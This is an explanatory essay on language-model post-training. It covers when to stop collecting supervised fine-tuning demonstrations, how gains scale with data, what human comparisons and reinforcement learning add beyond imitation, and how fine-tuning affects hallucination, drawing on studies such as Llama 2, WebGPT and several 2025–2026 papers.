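The win rate comes closest to measuring what a developer wants to know, but it depends on the judge. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 general chat demonstrations of the LIMA dataset and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The chat-trained copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics-trained copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses side by side, it preferred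 the chat-trained copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained copy 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o did favor the more accurate model on questions that required combining several facts.

The researchers also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 task-specific examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500. A judge who focuses mainly on form would therefore see a flat win rate long before the model stopped improving.

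### Why Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known decision to stop collecting demonstrations. Meta's team began SFT with public instruction data, but found much of the available data too uniform and too poor for training a chat model. They set aside millions of these examples and paid vendors for new ones, in which annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer. A few thousand of the new examples noticeably improved the results. The team judged that tens of thousands were enough for high quality, and stopped at 27,540.

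The Llama 2 team checked the quality of its demonstrations by manually comparing 180 human-written answers with samples from the SFT model. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive with the human ones. They concluded that annotators' time would be better spent comparing model responses, and collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches, about 51 for every demonstration. The reward model's accuracy was still rising with more data when they finished.

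The check supports less than people often attribute to it. Suppose that reviewers had preferred the model's answer in exactly half of the 180 cases. The 95% interval for the true rate is then

$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{180}} \approx 0.5 \pm 0.073,$$

or from about 43% to 57%. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would take nearly 1,100 examples. If the 180 had covered ten kinds of request equally, each kind would have had 18 examples and an interval of 23 points either way, so the model could have been far behind on several of them. Rare failures would also have been easy to miss. A serious error that occurs in one response in a hundred has a 16% chance of not appearing at all in 180.

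The check's main weakness was that it measured parity at only one dataset size, which more examples would not have fixed. It could not show whether the model would have improved with 55,000 demonstrations, or with 27,540 from better writers. Touvron and colleagues had found that models trained on data from different vendors performed very differently, so parity with one vendor's annotators was not a limit on what SFT could do.

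Meta's decision was still reasonable, because a model that already writes about as well as its annotators will learn little from more of their writing on prompts the data already cover. This was Meta's own reason. The team also continued to train by imitation in later rounds, using rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where the reward model selected demonstrations from the model's own responses in place of ones written by annotators.

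Meta's total of 27,540 demonstrations is a poor target today. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a model built to work as an agent on the command line, went through two stages of SFT, on more than 240 billion and 50 billion tokens, before reinforcement learning. Even at 1,000 tokens each, Meta's demonstrations would come to about a ten-thousandth of that combined amount.

### Diminishing returns without a hard stop

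Raghavendra and colleagues measured what the Llama 2 check could not, by fine-tuning models on steadily larger sets of demonstrations, mostly between 100 and 10,000. Performance $P$, in percent, followed a power law in the number of demonstrations $D$:

$$P = a D^{1/b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. Each doubling of the data multiplies performance by $2^{1/b}$, whatever the starting point. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$, so a doubling raises the score by 9.5% of its current value. The formula gives 48.0% correct at 1,000 demonstrations, 52.5% at 2,000 and 57.5% at 4,000. The first doubling adds 4.5 points for 1,000 more demonstrations, and the second adds 5.0 points for 2,000 more. The gain per demonstration nearly halves, but the curve has no definite stopping point.

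| Llama 3 8B, by training data | $b$ | Relative gain from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7.66 | 9.5% |
| Questions combining several facts | 7.77 | 9.3% |
| Following instructions, Conifer dataset | 11.90 | 6.0% |
| Following instructions, Dolly dataset | 21.12 | 3.3% |
| Programming | 23.43 | 3.0% |

The law must break down somewhere outside the range the researchers tested, because for mathematics it gives a score of 100% at about 280,000 demonstrations and scores above 100% beyond that. Within the tested range, a small test can make a rising curve look flat. For programming, the fitted curve gives a score of about 40% at 10,000 demonstrations, and another 10,000 would add 1.2 points. The test has only 164 problems, so a score near 40% has a standard error of almost 4 points.

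The choice of axis can also make steady growth look like a plateau. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained an agent to repair software and reports that the share of issues resolved grew logarithmically, from 6.2% with no demonstrations to 57.8% with 60,000, with a plateau beginning beyond 48,000. Going from 48,000 to 60,000 is only a third of a doubling, so logarithmic growth would look nearly flat there even if the trend had continued. When results are plotted against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, logarithmic growth becomes a straight line and a real plateau appears as a bend.

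The number of demonstrations at which gains level off varies enormously. The two remaining studies in the table are *SFT-TA* (2025), which fine-tuned models to find themes in qualitative research data, and *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), which trained a model on synthetic tasks built from altered public documents.

| Study | Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SFT-TA* | 100 to 900 | Win rate levels off near 300 |
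| *Learning to Learn from Context* | 100 to 9,625 | Score rises from 16.0 to 22.8 without leveling off |
| *SWE-Master* | 0 to 60,000 | Issues resolved rise from 6.2% to 57.8%, more slowly at the end |
| *EvoLM* | 50,000 to 400,000 | Scores on familiar kinds of problem rise throughout |

Performance on a narrow task with a fixed format can level off after a few hundred demonstrations, while performance on a broad task may still be improving after hundreds of thousands. The number of demonstrations another project used is therefore little help in deciding when to stop.

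### A limit of SFT or of the demonstrations

When a curve flattens, the cause may be the demonstrations rather than SFT itself. The two instruction-following rows in the table of doublings use the same model and test but different datasets. At 5,000 demonstrations, the fitted curves give 64% for Conifer and 46% for Dolly. Conifer's prompts contain detailed constraints like those in the test, while Dolly's are mostly plain questions. A team that had only Dolly might conclude that SFT had little more to offer, when a different dataset would have added about 17 points. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) argues more generally that gains depend on how much of the range of tasks the examples cover and how much information each one contains, and that adding examples doesn't necessarily increase either.

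Two 2025 studies of long-form writing appear to be evidence against SFT itself. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) started with a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model and made a stronger version by pretraining it further on 30 billion tokens of books, reports and papers. They then applied SFT and reinforcement learning separately to each version. An AI judge compared the resulting models' responses to 100 writing tasks with those of six other models, producing Elo ratings.

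| Training | Original model | Stronger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 964 | 971 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1221 | 1447 | 226 |

A gain of 7 points means the stronger version would win about 51% of contests with the weaker one, while 226 points corresponds to 79%. The researchers say the quality of the demonstrations constrained SFT. They may be right, but the experiment can't establish this because they used one mix of demonstrations throughout and didn't vary its size or quality.

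The comparison also favored reinforcement learning in several ways. The models trained with it planned their text in a separate thinking step before writing. When the team trained the original model without that step, reinforcement learning reached 668, far below SFT's 964. The extra pretraining included a small amount of text from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, which prepared the stronger version for that format. The judge and the main reward model were both built on Qwen2.5-72B, so their scores may share biases. Human evaluators compared the final model with other companies' models, not with the SFT version.

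In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) doubled the number of demonstrations from 12,000 to 24,000, but a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three writing benchmarks barely changed, going from 82.17 to 82.00 out of 100. They also tried better demonstrations, collecting responses from four stronger models to about 3,000 prompts and fine-tuning further on the best ones. The score was again 82.00. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts raised it to 84.49. During this training, an AI judge compared each new response with one of the collected ones, so the model had to write something better instead of copying them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern, scoring 84.04 after supervised fine-tuning, 84.07 after further fine-tuning on the better responses and 87.29 after reinforcement learning.

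These results are harder to attribute to the demonstrations. On the prompts selected from one of the two datasets, the best available response scored about 9 points higher than the model's own, but the model gained nothing from imitating these better responses. People who compared responses to 100 prompts also preferred those from the models trained with reinforcement learning to those from the best SFT models.

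Yet a model with 14 billion parameters reached 85.99 after SFT on the same kind of data, a higher score than the smaller model from the same family reached with reinforcement learning. The plateau at 82 comes from one small model trained with one recipe. The study shows that SFT can stall even when better demonstrations are available, but not that it has to. It also gives no direct evidence about human comparisons, because the judge in training was an AI.

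### When a better SFT score leads to a worse final model

A team that plans a second stage has another reason not to stop at the highest SFT score, because that score may not predict the final one well. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with SFT and then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

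Much of the mismatch came from repeating the same demonstrations and from choosing short, easy ones. Mistral NeMo 12B's SFT score kept improving for up to four passes over the data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Short, easy demonstrations raised the SFT score quickly but left the model worse after reinforcement learning. With Qwen3, SFT greatly raised the intermediate score but didn't improve the final one.

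The likely explanation is that heavy SFT narrows the range of responses available for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Kang and colleagues therefore measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ are correct, the estimate for one problem is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

A model that always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 5% with one attempt per problem. So does a model that solves every problem on 5% of its attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the first model still solves 5%, but the second solves about 96% at least once, so reinforcement learning has correct answers to reward on far more problems.

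In the experiments that varied the number of demonstrations and passes, the ranking of SFT models by ordinary score correlated with the final ranking at 0.75 for Llama and 0.78 for Mistral. Ranking by Pass@64 raised the correlations to 0.95 and 0.92, and held-out loss did nearly as well. However, held-out loss cannot rank models trained on different datasets, because it also depends on how closely each dataset resembles the held-out examples.

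Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report a similar reversal. They limited how far each step of SFT could raise the probability of a token. After SFT, their model scored lower on mathematics than one trained with the ordinary method (46.98 against 47.99), but it scored higher once both had gone through reinforcement learning (53.31 against 52.40).

More SFT data can still help. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on up to 889,000 worked solutions and found that using more of them raised the level that reinforcement learning could later reach. They advise switching to reinforcement learning once the held-out loss is flat or rising slightly. This is compatible with the advice of Kang and colleagues, who warn against repeating data so much that the loss climbs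 steeply. Both recommendations come from work on mathematics with automatically checked answers. The same reasoning should apply to reinforcement learning from human comparisons, but neither team tested this.

### A stopping procedure

A team can measure the value of more demonstrations by training on random subsets of those it already has. For example, it could use an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of them, with each subset contained in the next and the training recipe held constant. The four runs together take less compute than two full ones. Each run should make only one or two passes over its data, so that differences between runs reflect new data and not repetition. The team should repeat the two largest runs with different random seeds, because small differences between single runs could be due to chance.

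Before training, the team should set aside some demonstrations for measuring loss and a separate set of at least 1,000 prompts from real use for measuring quality. The team must remove any near-copies of these prompts from the training data. Ding and colleagues found and removed overlaps between their training and test problems by using a language model to measure similarity. The team should also label each test prompt by the kind of request, because an average score can hide a skill that is still improving.

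The most useful plot shows quality against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, with held-out loss on a second panel. To measure quality, annotators compare responses from the full-data model and the half-data model without knowing which is which. A win rate against a much weaker model would approach 100% and stop being informative. For tasks with right or wrong answers, the team should plot accuracy separately, because the win rate was a very poor measure of mathematics performance in Raghavendra and colleagues' test.

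The gain from the last doubling of the data is the best available forecast of the gain from the next, which would require as many new demonstrations as the team has collected so far. The team should decide in advance how large a gain would justify collecting them. Suppose it requires a win rate of 55% over the half-data model. If the full-data model wins 51% of 1,000 comparisons, the interval runs from about 48% to 54%, and the team can reasonably stop collecting demonstrations of the same kind. With 180 comparisons, the same 51% would give an interval from 44% to 58%, which doesn't rule out a 55% win rate. *What Broke & Why*, a guide by Verma, mentions an evaluation on 36 examples that produced a different ranking when extended to 500.

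When adding demonstrations no longer improves the model, the quality of the existing ones may still be the problem. To check, the team can replace a tenth of them with the same number from its best writers or a stronger model, mostly for the requests its own model handles worst, and train again. If the model improves, better demonstrations are still worth collecting.

The last check is whether the SFT model's responses to the same prompt vary enough in quality for comparisons to be useful. For a few hundred prompts, the team samples four responses and asks one reviewer to pick the best. A second reviewer then compares that pick with a random one of the other three, without knowing which is which. If the second reviewer prefers the pick well over half the time, the model already produces some responses that people recognize as better than its usual ones. Touvron and colleagues used a similar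 measure, the gap between the highest and median reward among many samples, to estimate how much the model could gain from training on its best responses.

| More demonstrations | Better demonstrations | Picked response | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help enough to justify the cost | Not yet tested | Not yet tested | Keep collecting |
| Do not help | Help | Not yet tested | Replace or improve the demonstrations |
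| Do not help | Do not help | Clearly preferred | Move on to comparisons |
| Do not help | Do not help | Not preferred | Check the reviewers and how varied the samples are, or try a stronger pretrained model |

When the team moves on, it should keep several SFT checkpoints. Following Kang and colleagues, it can immediately discard those with both a lower quality score and a higher held-out loss. On tasks without right answers, the picked-response test can stand in for Pass@64 to help choose among the rest. If two checkpoints remain close, the team has to run reinforcement learning from both to the end, because the model that improves fastest at the start does not always finish highest.

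## What comparisons can teach that demonstrations cannot

Once further demonstrations have stopped helping, comparisons are worth collecting only if they provide something that demonstrations lack. Researchers have proposed four possibilities: a way to exceed the annotators' own writing ability, information about the model's bad responses, practice on the model's own text, and an incentive to admit ignorance. Each proposal has a serious reply, usually a way to get the same benefit from demonstrations.

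### Getting past the annotators' own ability

Many members of the Llama 2 team initially preferred demonstrations because each one gives the model more to learn from. Touvron and colleagues explain why they changed their minds in a passage headed "Beyond Human Supervision". Even skilled annotators vary a lot in how well they write. A model trained with SFT learns to imitate all of their writing, including the worst, and can't do better than the best annotators. When annotators compare responses, the reward model learns to give bad ones low scores. Annotators can also prefer a response that none of them would have written, much as people who can't paint can still criticize a painting.

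As evidence, the researchers plot reward scores for successive versions of the model, and the lowest-scoring responses gradually disappear. This shows that training removed what the reward model scored low, as RLHF should, but not that annotators could judge responses they could not have written themselves. The researchers only "posit" that RLHF explains why models now write better than people on some tasks.

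A simple calculation shows how much a judge can add. Suppose the quality of annotators' responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and an SFT model has learned to imitate them perfectly. Its responses have the same average and spread as theirs, so it wins half its contests with them. Now draw $n$ responses from the model and let a judge pick one. Let $Q$ be a response's true quality and $S$ the judge's impression of it, both in standard deviations from the mean, with correlation $\rho$. Then

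$$Q = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{picked}}] = \rho\, m_n,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the part of quality that the judge misses and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The judge picks the highest $S$, which has no bearing on $\varepsilon$, so that part averages zero.

| Responses drawn | Gain, perfect judge | Gain, $\rho = 0.5$ | Win rate over one random response, perfect judge | Win rate, $\rho = 0.5$ |
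|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 67% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 80% | 65% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 94% | 74% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 98% | 81% |

A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with actual quality picks the better of two random responses two thirds of the time, about as often as the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' test. The model gains half as much from such a judge as from a perfect one, which is still enough to take it well past its annotators' average.

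The judge's writing ability matters here only if $\rho$ is lower among responses better than the judge could write. Developers can also train the model on the picked responses and repeat the process. When this judge picks from sets of four, the picked responses still have 93% of the original spread. A second round can therefore add nearly as much as the first if the judge remains as accurate, whereas another round of imitating the same writers would add nothing.

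### How WebGPT beat its demonstrators

The best-known early result of this kind is OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), which trained GPT-3 models to answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model uses a text-only web browser, and at each step it reads a summary of the current page and issues a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. When it finishes browsing, it writes an answer from the passages it has quoted.

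A pretrained model does not know these commands, so the team first collected about 6,000 demonstrations. Annotators then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team trained the reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. Annotators could check each answer against the sources it quoted.

The largest model's best-of-64 answers beat the imitating model's in 68% of comparisons and the human demonstrators' own answers in 56%. With reinforcement learning alone, the model's answers beat the imitating model's only 58% of the time. The team suggests several reasons for the difference: repeated attempts help when web pages are unpredictable, reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, and the reward model had mostly seen answers produced without reinforcement learning.

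Under the normal model above, a 68% win rate from 64 draws implies a correlation of only about 0.3 between the reward model's scores and true quality, if the evaluators made no mistakes. They surely made some, so the true correlation was probably higher. Still, a reward model whose scores correlate fairly weakly with quality can be useful for choosing among many responses.

Each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the imitating model's reward by about 0.13, equivalent to a 53% win rate over the previous version. The same gain as best-of-64, a 68% win rate, corresponds to a reward difference of 0.75. If the trend had continued, that would have taken nearly six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations. However, best-of-64 generates 64 answers for every one it returns.

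### Filtering, editing and less random sampling

The WebGPT paper took the 56% win rate as evidence that human feedback was essential, since a model that only imitates people should not beat them more than half the time. It conceded that such a model might do so by being less noisy than people. Suppose 60% of annotators answer a question correctly and the rest all make the same mistake. A perfect imitator is right 60% of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, raises this to $0.36/(0.36+0.16) \approx 69\%$, and at temperature zero the model is always right.

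Tuning the imitating model's temperature and its number of passes over the data closed much of the gap that the WebGPT team had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. But lowering the temperature helps only when the most common answer is a good one, and in open-ended writing the most common answer may just be bland.

A developer can also filter the demonstrations. Keeping the best quarter raises their average quality by 1.27 standard deviations if the judge is perfect, and by 0.64 if the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Both gains are slightly larger than those from picking the best of four model responses with the same judge. Filtering addresses the Llama 2 team's concern about badly written demonstrations, but the developer pays for four demonstrations to keep one, while additional model responses cost very little.

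Annotators can go beyond filtering by choosing the best of several model responses, correcting its mistakes and using the result as a demonstration. The edited response may well be better than anything the annotator could have written from scratch, so SFT on such text is not limited by how well annotators write on their own. Filtering and editing both depend on people judging text, so they support the idea that judgments are valuable, but they weaken the claim that developers need reinforcement learning to benefit from those judgments.

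### Learning which responses are bad

In an essay on why chat models need reinforcement learning, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) points out that demonstrations give only positive feedback. If a teacher chooses all the examples and carelessly omits the case that would expose a wrong rule, the learner can end up with that rule. A learner who can try an answer and find out whether it is right is much harder to mislead. Goldberg counts any training with an external score as reinforcement learning, so his argument supports using comparisons whatever the algorithm.

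SFT does lower the probability of some responses, because probabilities must add up to one, but it can't tell good alternatives from bad ones. Let $z_j$ be the model's raw score for token $j$ and $p_j$ the resulting probability. When the demonstration's next token is $y$, the SFT loss changes with $z_j$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the demonstration's token and 0 for every other. Training therefore pushes down each alternative in proportion to its probability. Suppose a summary of the beach post begins "Going on my first" and the demonstration continues with "ever". The model gives a probability of 0.3 to "real", which would also be fine, and 0.3 to "post-breakup", which would be false. SFT pushes both down equally. A comparison between the two versions would tell them apart.

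*ORPO* (2024) shows that this negative signal can be too weak to make bad responses less likely, or so strong that it makes good ones less likely too. The method adds a term to the SFT loss that favors a chosen response over a rejected one. When the term had a weight of 0.1, chosen responses became more likely, but rejected ones did not become less likely. At 0.5, chosen responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely, as intended. At 1.0, both became less likely, with the rejected responses falling further.

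The main reply is that enough good demonstrations would teach the same lesson indirectly. If competent writers never produce the false version, a model that imitates them well enough won't either. Goldberg acknowledges that a negligent teacher may or may not be a problem in practice. Comparisons should be most useful for mistakes that the model makes often and the demonstrations rarely address.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

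Another reply is that developers can get negative examples without asking anyone to judge them. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain why experts behave as they do. With the optimal policy from the RLHF objective, which reweights the reference model by $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$, the log-probability of a demonstration $y$ has the gradient

$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

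Training raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the average reward of the model's own responses. The model learns from its own text, as in RLHF, but the only human input is the demonstrations.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), introduced in 2024, applies this idea with the DPO loss. It treats each demonstration as the preferred response and a sample from the previous version of the model as the rejected one, then repeats with the updated model. Training stops having an effect once the model writes exactly like the demonstrators.

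This makes SPIN useful while the model is clearly worse than its annotators, but much less useful once the model writes as well as they do, because about half of SPIN's preferences are then wrong. For the beach post, SPIN would rank the user's misleading "First date after 3 years in a relationship" above the model's accurate "Going on my first ever date tomorrow", an error that a person comparing the two could correct.

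DITTO, another method from 2024, works with fewer than ten demonstrations from one person. It ranks them above the model's own responses, and ranks responses from later versions of the model above those from earlier ones. This makes sense when the goal is to write like that person, because the demonstrations are then the standard. When the goal is general quality, a reward inferred from demonstrations can help the model surpass its demonstrators only if it captures what they were trying to achieve. That is often unclear from demonstrations alone, because they reflect the writers' habits and mistakes as well as their aims.

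### Training on the model's own text

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, but when it answers a user, it predicts from tokens it has generated itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) gives the usual argument that this matters because small errors accumulate and take the response further and further from the training data.

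*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) offers a simple calculation of the worst case. Suppose the model makes an error at each step with probability $\epsilon$ and never recovers. If the first error comes at step $t$ of $H$, it spoils the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\approx\;\frac{\epsilon H^2}{2}$$

when $\epsilon H$ is small. With one error per thousand tokens, a 300-token response loses about 41 tokens on average and a 600-token response about 149.

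Mixing the model's own tokens into the training text does not solve the problem by itself. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) gives the example of the demonstration "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the demonstration's fifth word, so training teaches it to write "walk" twice. A score for the whole response avoids this because it does not require a correct next token after every possible mistake. RLHF provides such scores for on-policy data, meaning responses from the model being trained. Comparisons of other models' responses provide them less directly.

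Imitation has better theoretical guarantees than this calculation suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes imitation with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the older analysis bounds the expected shortfall by a multiple of $RH\log|\Pi|/n$, where $R$ is the highest possible total score, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from and $n$ the number of demonstrations. The new bound is a multiple of $R\log|\Pi|/n$, without the factor $H$. It comes from limiting how far the distribution of whole responses can be from the expert's, rather than limiting the error at each step and adding up the possible damage. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

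The result assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that without this assumption, the error of next-token training relative to the best available policy can grow at least in proportion to response length. This case is realistic because a small model may be unable to match an annotator who looks up facts before writing.

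The experimental evidence is mixed. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports some loss of quality when models continue from their own text, but the loss did not grow as that text got longer, and the models partly recovered from their errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a stronger effect on a task with many turns. They gave models a list of words with assigned numbers and asked them to keep a running total. The larger the share of wrong totals the researchers inserted into the conversation, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. This also happened with models of over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history.

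Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have led them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or they may have ignored their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers and hiding the history from ordinary models also helped. Their experiment also provides no direct evidence about human comparisons.

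Demonstrations can teach a model to recover from mistakes if they include both mistakes and corrections. Annotators normally submit only finished text, so demonstrations rarely show anyone noticing an error and fixing it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on examples with errors and corrections reduced models' tendency to overlook their own mistakes by 76%. The gain extended to mathematics problems, although over 98% of the examples came from other subjects.

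A team can judge how much exposure bias matters for its own model with fairly little work. When annotators compare the SFT model's responses with demonstrations, they are judging text the model wrote from its own earlier tokens, so their verdicts reflect any accumulated errors. If the responses match the demonstrations when short but fall behind when long, exposure bias is a possible cause. If they do equally well at every length, exposure bias is a weak reason to add RLHF.

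### Imitation and invented facts

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, presented another argument in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing something like a network of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it how to use them. Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model already contains that fact, it learns to state it, but if not, it learns to answer confidently without the information. Annotators can't avoid examples that teach the second behavior because they don't know which facts the model contains.

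Goldberg developed the argument in more detail and limited it to questions that the model must answer from memory, which excludes summarizing a supplied text or writing a story. When a demonstration gives an answer the model does not know, the model may memorize that one answer, which does little harm. But developers want the model to generalize from its examples, and generalizing from this one means making up answers when it does not know them.

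Rewards can create a reason to abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $c$. A model that is right with probability $p$ does better by answering only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 3$, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Demonstrations in which every question gets an answer contain no such threshold. Schulman thought that SFT could teach a model phrases for expressing uncertainty, while reinforcement learning would teach it when to use them.

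Human comparisons produce the right threshold only if annotators notice invented answers. If they mistake three quarters of these for correct answers and reward them, a wrong answer earns $0.75 - 0.25\times 3 = 0$ on average, and the model has no reason to abstain. Schulman also noted that comparisons record which answer is better but not by how much, and that current RLHF rewards what sounds convincing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed the research in 2026 and concluded that RLHF's effect on hallucination "remains debated".

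### Tests of the hallucination argument

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran an early controlled test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They varied the share of fine-tuning examples whose answers the model did not already know. The model learned these examples slowly, and its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion as it learned them.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked whether Schulman's explanation accounts for this. They fine-tuned models on 8,000 facts the models knew and 8,000 they did not. Accuracy on other known facts rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as a model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training data contained only known facts.

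To test whether SFT was simply teaching the models to answer without knowledge, the team taught them which countries invented places were in. Some places had city-like names such as Bergadena, while others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. A million facts about city-like names cut accuracy on known facts by 39 points, but a million about random identifiers cut it by at most 4. If the models were simply learning to answer without knowledge, both sets should have done similar harm. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently makes a model more likely to place Milan there too, because it represents the two names in similar ways. When the team penalized the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself during SFT, the original 15-point loss shrank to about 2, without any comparisons.

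Kaplan and colleagues provide good evidence about why models forget facts, but they counted only wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly. Schulman and Goldberg were concerned with questions whose answers the model never knew. A model that had learned to guess the answers to those questions too would score no worse on Kaplan and colleagues' measure.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the original claim in *Stick to What You Know*. They split 3,468 demonstrations into separate claims and asked the pretrained model about each factual claim in five differently worded questions, sampling two answers to each. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a matching answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. For Qwen3 4B, about 79% of factual claims passed. A stronger model then rewrote the demonstrations without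 the factual claims that failed, or replaced a demonstration with a refusal if too little of it remained.

The researchers asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They also tested the released SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from their reported percentages.

| Model and training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
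|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, original demonstrations | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Qwen3 4B, rewritten demonstrations | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 3 7B, original demonstrations | 3 | 5,347 | about 9,000 |
| OLMo 3 7B, rewritten demonstrations | 120 | 3,730 | about 4,200 |
| Released OLMo 3 7B after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 |
| Released OLMo 3 7B after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 |

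For Qwen, rewriting removed over three quarters of the unsupported claims but also half of the supported ones. The DPO stage in OLMo's training removed fewer unsupported claims but did not reduce the supported ones, which looks better for a user who wants informative answers. The improvement did not hold in a second test on a wider range of subjects, where the share of supported claims fell slightly after DPO, from 77.9% to 76.6%. The released versions also come from a single training pipeline, so we can't tell from them how much the comparisons themselves contributed.

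The team's most informative experiment changed only which factual claims the demonstrations kept. Every version of the training data had 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals. When all the factual claims were known to the model, it refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, and 51.8% of the claims in the rest were supported. When half were known, it refused 13, and 39.5% of the claims were supported. When none were known, it refused 4, and 39.1% were supported. The fully known data had somewhat more claims per response, and the experiment covered one model and one dataset, but the results still support Schulman's account of how SFT encourages models to make things up.

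The same experiment weakens the conclusion that developers need reinforcement learning to fix the problem. The number of refusals in training stayed the same, but the model became far more likely to refuse when the other examples were rewritten to match its existing knowledge. SFT therefore taught it something about when to refuse, though imperfectly. In one test, half the questions were about things that do not exist. The model trained on rewritten demonstrations refused 79% of these, compared with 51% after ordinary SFT. But 37% of its refusals were to answerable questions, up from 32%.

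Goldberg's argument assumed that developers can't find out what a model knows. Becker and colleagues show that developers can estimate it, though this takes many questions per demonstration. *PRISM* (2026) describes related methods that filter demonstrations by how familiar their content is to the model. A developer who uses demonstrations as annotators wrote them still faces the problem Goldberg described.

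### When a stronger model writes the demonstrations

Many developers now fine-tune on a stronger model's responses instead of human writing. This raises the limit of imitation to the stronger model's level, so the Llama 2 team's argument is much weaker for a smaller model that is still well behind. But that limit may be hard to reach. In Lei and colleagues' writing experiments, a small model gained nothing from further fine-tuning on better responses from stronger models, but did improve with reinforcement learning.

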